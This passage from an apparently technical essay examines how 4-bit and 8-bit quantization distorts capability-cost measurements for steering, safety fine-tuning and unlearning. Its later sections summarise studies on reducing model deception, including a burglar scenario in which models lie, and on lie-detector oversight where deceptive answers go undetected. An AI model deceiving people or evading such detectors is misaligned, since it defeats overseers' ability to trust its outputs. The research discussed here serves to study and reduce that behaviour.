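They compared costs at the same behavioural effect, not the same steering strength. Let E(α) be the measured behaviour at strength α. They took the most extreme value of E in the 16-bit run and set a target, E\*, at a fraction f of it. For each copy, they found the strength α\* at which its own E(α) reached the target, and measured the drop in its GSM8K accuracy at that strength. They tried f = 0.5, then 0.4 and 0.3, and accepted the first value at which the 16-bit model lost less than 10 points. For sentiment, the quantized copies needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the strength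 that the 16-bit models did.

The precision effect is the quantized copy's cost minus the 16-bit model's cost, so a positive number means steering damaged the quantized copy more. The table gives this effect in percentage points for sentiment steering, with 90% intervals.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
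| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| Pooled | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade set an equivalence margin of 3 points in advance. The pooled INT8 interval lies inside that margin, so they call the capability loss from steering equivalent at 8-bit and 16-bit. The NF4 interval extends past both ends of the margin, so that result is inconclusive. They present both results as descriptive because they had planned to pool twelve combinations of model and behaviour but had only three.

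The INT8 result is also a little weaker than it looks. Each model's interval is widened to allow for having only five runs, but the pooled interval doesn't appear to be widened to allow for having only three models. With the same kind of correction, it would run from about −3.9 to 2.0. It would then no longer show equivalence, but it would still rule out steering reducing capability by 3 points more at 8 bits than at 16.

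The NF4 average hides opposite effects in different models. At 4 bits, steering lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores slightly more than at 16 bits, but the drop for Mistral was 8 points smaller. Since steering lowered each model's score by only 2 to 5 points at 16 bits, an 8-point precision effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of model size. If a study found that steering lowered Mistral's score by 4 points at 16 bits but didn't lower a large 4-bit model's score, a rounding effect as large as Mistral's would more than account for the difference.

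The experiments on reasoning length gave no usable comparison of capability costs. On most models, the rule for setting E\* chose the point where steering had broken the model and the model returned nothing, so the target was meaningless. Only 3 of the 20 runs at 16 bits passed the 10-point limit. Bhandari and Wade later excluded strengths at which more than 10% of outputs failed. This gave more sensible targets, but for some models they had run GSM8K at strengths too far from the new ones to measure the capability cost well. They did find that the models broke down at about the same strengths at all three precisions.

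Together, the results are decent evidence that running a 7- to 9-billion-parameter model at 8 bits doesn't make this kind of steering reduce capability much more. They don't settle the effect of 4 bits and provide no evidence about large models. Bhandari and Wade considered a 70-billion-parameter model as their fourth but chose Gemma-2-9B. They therefore estimated the precision effect in small models (the second bracket in the formula above) but not the scale effect.

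### Baselines at the wrong precision

All of this assumes that each cost comes from a baseline at the same precision. If researchers take a 16-bit baseline from the model's official page and compare it with their modified 4-bit copy, they measure

$$\text{apparent cost} = C(\text{size},4) + \text{loss from rounding}$$

The second term can be as large as the first or much larger. These are Bhandari and Wade's GSM8K scores before any steering, in percent:

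| Model | 16-bit | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 90.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 87.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.7 | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5 | 48.0 | 36.5 |

The paper describes the first three models as varying by less than four points, although Gemma lost 5 points at 4 bits. Those losses are about as large as those from steering. Mistral's 18-point loss is several times larger. It isn't due to the particular sample, because a separate set of runs showed a similar gap, with scores of 54.4% and 35.1%.

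The opposite mismatch hides a loss of capability. A team might measure its baseline on a 4-bit copy, train an adapter (a small set of added weights) on that copy, and then merge the adapter into the original 16-bit weights for the final test. If the training lowered Mistral's score by 18 points, the merged model would score 36.5%, the same as the 4-bit baseline, and the training would seem to have caused no loss.

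The loss from rounding varies too much between models and tests for researchers to safely correct a mismatch by subtracting a published figure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that the same 4-bit format lowered the average benchmark score of a 3.7-billion-parameter model from 73.2 to 66.3 and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 79.4 to 77.3, but didn't lower the 32-billion-parameter model's score. The larger model lost more when Dutta and colleagues compared three 4-bit methods on MT-Bench, which has a maximum score of 10. Llama-2-7B lost 0.06 to 0.36 points, and Llama-2-70B lost 0.41 to 0.63.

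### Baselines that rounding has lowered

Matching the precision doesn't help if rounding has pushed the baseline close to the floor. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 4-bit copies of models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 24.0% at 16 bits and 8.0% at 4 bits with AWQ. An intervention that lowered this model's score by 10 points at 16 bits could lower it by at most 8 points at 4 bits. The 7-billion-parameter version went only from 72.5% to 69.8%, so its score could still fall by 10 points.

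Testing the small model at 4-bit as well may push its score close to the benchmark's floor, because 4-bit rounding often damages the smallest models most. The large model will then look worse than it should in comparison. Using an easier test, or a slightly larger model in place of the small one, avoids this problem.

Bhandari and Wade suggest that Mistral's lower steering cost at 4 bits is partly a floor effect, since the model had already lost 18 points. That doesn't fit their numbers very well. Steering lowered the 16-bit score by between 2 and 5 points, and the 4-bit cost was about 8 points lower, so steering must have raised the 4-bit copy's score by roughly 3 to 6 points. A floor effect can reduce a loss to zero but can't produce a gain, and a model that scores 35% on GSM8K is still well above the floor. Chance probably explains some of the result. Steering may also have changed the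 format of the 4-bit copy's answers so that the scoring program could read more of them.

### Training that also repairs the model

Unlike steering, fine-tuning a 4-bit model may hide some of the capability lost to safety training. To fine-tune a model that is too large to train at 16 bits, researchers often use QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a 4-bit copy. The adapter learns by correcting the rounded model's outputs, so it may also correct some of the errors that rounding introduced. If the safety training lowers the benchmark score by c points and these corrections raise it by r, the measured drop is only c − r.

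Suppose a model scores 70% at 16 bits and 64% at 4 bits. Safety training removes 5 points of ability, but the adapter also recovers 4 of the 6 points lost to rounding. The trained model scores 63%, so the training seems to have lowered the score by only 1 point. At 16 bits, the same training would have lowered it by 5 points because there would have been no rounding loss to recover.

Brief training can recover losses from rounding, at least when the training data resemble the test. Li, Su and colleagues collected problems that a model solved at 16 bits but not at 4. They cut off each failed solution at its first wrong step, had a stronger model finish it correctly, and trained the 4-bit model to prefer the corrected version. They report that as few as 332 examples and 3 to 5 minutes on one graphics card brought mathematical ability back towards the 16-bit level. In a comparison on two 3-billion-parameter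 models, training on the same number of ordinary maths examples gave scores only 1.7 points lower on average than training on the targeted ones, so the choice of examples may not matter much.

But the recovery wasn't uniform. In that comparison, 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.8% and 75.2% on GSM8K after the targeted training, while in the paper's main results both kinds of copy scored almost 80% before that training. Either the training made these copies worse at easy problems, or the two sets of tests used different settings.

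Twagirayezu and Mitra trained adapters on 4-bit copies of their five models, using 1,000 questions from the MedQA training set. On MedMCQA, the other medical exam, four of the five finished above their own 16-bit scores. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.8% to 36.0%, compared with 17.8% at 16 bits. Its adapter did more than repair the loss from quantization. Because the 16-bit score was below chance, the adapter probably taught the model how to answer this sort of question. On MedQA, all five models finished below their 16-bit scores, though one by only a tenth of a point.

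Neither study used safety data. Training on mathematics or medical questions is much more likely to restore benchmark scores than training to refuse harmful requests, so it is only a possibility that safety training hides its own capability loss in this way. Xie and colleagues' 4-bit fine-tuning left s1.1-7B slightly more accurate than before, and that result is worth checking for this effect.

Researchers could easily control for this by training a second adapter on the same 4-bit model for the same number of steps, using ordinary conversations unrelated to safety or the benchmark. In the invented case, if this adapter made the same repairs, the model would score 68%, 5 points above the safety-trained model's 63%. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit baselines also gives a rough limit on how much damage an adapter can repair. If a model scores 70% at 16 bits and 69% at 4, that limit is about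 a point, though the adapter could also raise the score by teaching the model the answer format.

### Edits that rounding removes

Some researchers change a model at 16 bits and round it to 4 bits afterwards. Rounding can undo part of the change, which may remove both the safety benefit and the capability cost.

This first attracted attention in work on unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts or facts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models that had apparently forgotten the material did much worse on tests of forgetting after rounding to 4 bits, with every rounding method tested. At 8 bits they did about as well as at full precision. Unlearning methods that preserve general ability change the weights very little, and the paper argues that these changes are too small to alter the rounded values. In its example, a weight at zero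 must move by 12.5 units to reach the next 4-bit value, but by only 0.78 to reach the next 8-bit value.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) links the small weight changes to the learning rates that unlearning usually requires, roughly 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup>. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar account. If an edit is smaller than half the distance between rounded values, the old and new weights are likely to round to the same value.

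Whether a small edit survives rounding depends on where the weight starts. In the group of eight weights used to explain rounding, the rounded values were 0.05 apart. An edit that lowers a weight from 0.030 to 0.028 has no effect, because both round to 0.05. But an edit that lowers a weight from 0.026 to 0.024 crosses the midpoint, so the rounded weight drops from 0.05 to zero, 25 times as far as intended. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounded values, about 4% of edits this small will cross a midpoint. Rounding therefore erases most of the edits and greatly enlarges a few. The average change stays about the same, but it falls on only a few weights, and it is hard to predict how much of the intended behaviour will survive.

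In practice this varies by method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared several methods by how much of the supposedly forgotten material the model still reproduced. On one measure, the model scored 99.7 before unlearning. The SimNPO method reduced this to zero at full precision, but rounding to 4 bits raised it to 71.3. The paper's own method scored 0.9 at both precisions. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, scored zero at both, but a model too damaged to write anything would get the same score.

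Several proposed remedies make the changes larger and more concentrated. The paper on low-rank adaptation does this by training adapters, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) restricts the edits to a few layers. The latter also reports the share of edited weights that moved by at least half the distance between rounded values, which is useful to anyone who plans to compress an edited model.

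The same thing could happen to a safety intervention. If a team edits a large model at 16 bits, rounds it to 4 bits and finds no loss of capability, the rounding may have removed most of the edit. Measuring the safety effect on the same 4-bit copy would show whether it had. Steering vectors and adapters that stay separate from the rounded weights don't have this problem.

### What published claims can bear

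*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) examines how a model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", shifts its answer to another question about the same thing. It covers 22 open-weight models. Those with up to 32 billion parameters ran at 16 bits, and the two largest, with 70 and 72 billion, ran in NF4, a 4-bit format. Removing a single direction from the models' activations eliminated most of the shift. In 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models this raised perplexity by at most 1.3%, and MMLU scores changed by at most 3.5 points.

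To check the effect of precision, Armstrong also ran five of the models with 14 to 32 billion parameters at 4 bits. Armstrong used a correlation to measure how well a model's internal representations of two questions predicted the size of the shift. That correlation changed by at most 0.09, and the share of the shift that remained after the intervention changed by at most 0.03.

The study has good evidence for its claim that this correlation rises with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.43 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.83 at 32 billion, with every model at 16 bits. The Llama comparison mixes precisions, but the rise from 0.70 to 0.85 is larger than any change Armstrong found from rounding.

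The check is less help with another claim, that in larger models the shift depends on more attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The ten most important heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest models but only 28% to 40% of it in the two largest. Both of the largest models were 4-bit copies, and neither of the check's two measures covers how the effect is spread across heads.

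Armstrong doesn't claim that the capability cost vanishes with scale, and the results wouldn't support that claim. The one model with a clearly larger perplexity increase, about 10%, was Gemma-2-27B, which is among the larger models and ran at 16 bits. Claiming that the intervention has almost no capability cost at 70 billion parameters would require repeating the precision check for perplexity and MMLU.

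*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) makes a broader claim from less evidence. It introduces AUSteer, a steering method meant to raise accuracy, and tests it on a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B so that the model fits on a consumer graphics card. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on BoolQ, 0.6 on COPA and 1.8 on WinoGrande, three tests of reading and common sense. The paper presents these gains, along with results from a 30-billion-parameter model, as confirmation that the method scales. The gains show that AUSteer can work on this 4-bit copy, but they could partly come from offsetting the damage caused by rounding. Testing a small model with and without 4-bit rounding would help separate that effect from improvement the method would produce anyway. The COPA gain is also tiny, at three questions out of 500.

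The precision also varies, though less obviously, across the three models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues fine-tuned each model to process prompts about itself and prompts about another person more similarly, hoping to reduce deception. In the test scenario, the model is asked to recommend a room to a burglar and can lie to protect an expensive object. The listed training settings include 4-bit quantization for the smallest and largest models but not for the middle one.

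| Model | 4-bit training listed | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | No | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | Yes | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Carauleanu and colleagues point out that deception fell most in the larger models. Precision is unlikely to explain the difference between the 7-billion and 78-billion-parameter models, since both were trained at 4 bits. But the models come from different families, and the two larger models had a learning rate nine times higher, so size may not explain the difference either.

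The capability cost went the other way, rising from nothing in the smallest model to 0.46 points on MT-Bench in the largest, which has 78 billion parameters. The paper doesn't state the precision of its baselines, and rounding alone could explain a loss of that size. Dutta and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-2-70B's score on the same benchmark by 0.41 to 0.63 points. If the baseline came from a 16-bit copy and the later score from a 4-bit one, the fine-tuning itself may not have lowered the score. If both scores came from 4-bit copies, the fine-tuning probably caused the loss.

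### Remedies, from cheapest to most expensive

The first remedy is one extra run of the unmodified model, at the same precision as the modified one, to serve as a baseline. Researchers should also report the 16-bit score if they have it, to show how much ability rounding had already removed. The baseline corrects the measured capability loss for the large model, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of precision.

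To separate the effect of model size from the effect of quantization, researchers need to run the small model at 4 bits too, with the same quantization method. If the intervention involves training, they should repeat the training on the small 4-bit model instead of quantizing the version they already trained. The control for adapter repair also takes the least compute on the small model.

Using one precision throughout a study is better still. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, with five Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used a lie detector, which reads a model's activations, to decide which training examples needed careful labelling. They froze every model's original weights at 4 bits and trained adapters on top. With the most sensitive detector, the share of answers that were deceptive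 and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Because rounding tends to hurt small models more, using a single precision doesn't guarantee that the same trend would appear at 16 bits. They therefore repeated the training with 16-bit weights at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and at 70 billion the 4-bit and 16-bit rates of undetected deception agreed within the error bars. They didn't measure the effect on general capabilities, so their results can't show the capability cost.

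The large model needs about twice as much memory at 8 bits as at 4. *LLM.int8()* (2022), which introduced a widely used 8-bit method, reports that four 24 GB consumer cards could run a 66-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but only a 30-billion-parameter one at 16. Armstrong's two 48 GB cards could probably have held an 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose weights would take up about 71 GB.

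An 8-bit copy is usually much closer to the original than a 4-bit copy. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that 8-bit rounding never took more than 1.9% of a model's score on a multiple-choice test. But Mistral lost 6.5 points on GSM8K in Bhandari and Wade's tests, so researchers should first compare 8 and 16 bits on a smaller model from the same family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used 8 bits as a control on a 32-billion-parameter model. The steering effect was 4.9 at 16 bits and 4.3 at 8, with overlapping intervals. Quantization is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect, although the overlap doesn't establish that the two values are equal.

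The most direct check is to rent enough hardware to run the large model at 16 bits, with and without the intervention, on a preselected random subset of the questions. This measures C(large, 16) and gives a rough estimate of how much rounding changes the cost in the large model. With 400 GSM8K problems and typical churn at both precisions, the difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit costs has a standard error of about 2 points. If rounding makes no difference, a subset of this size has an 80% chance of ruling out a 16-bit cost 5 points higher than the 4-bit cost, but it can't rule out one 2 points higher. For an intervention that seems to have no cost in a large 4-bit model, that may be enough to exclude serious damage at 16 bits, but not to show that the cost has vanished.
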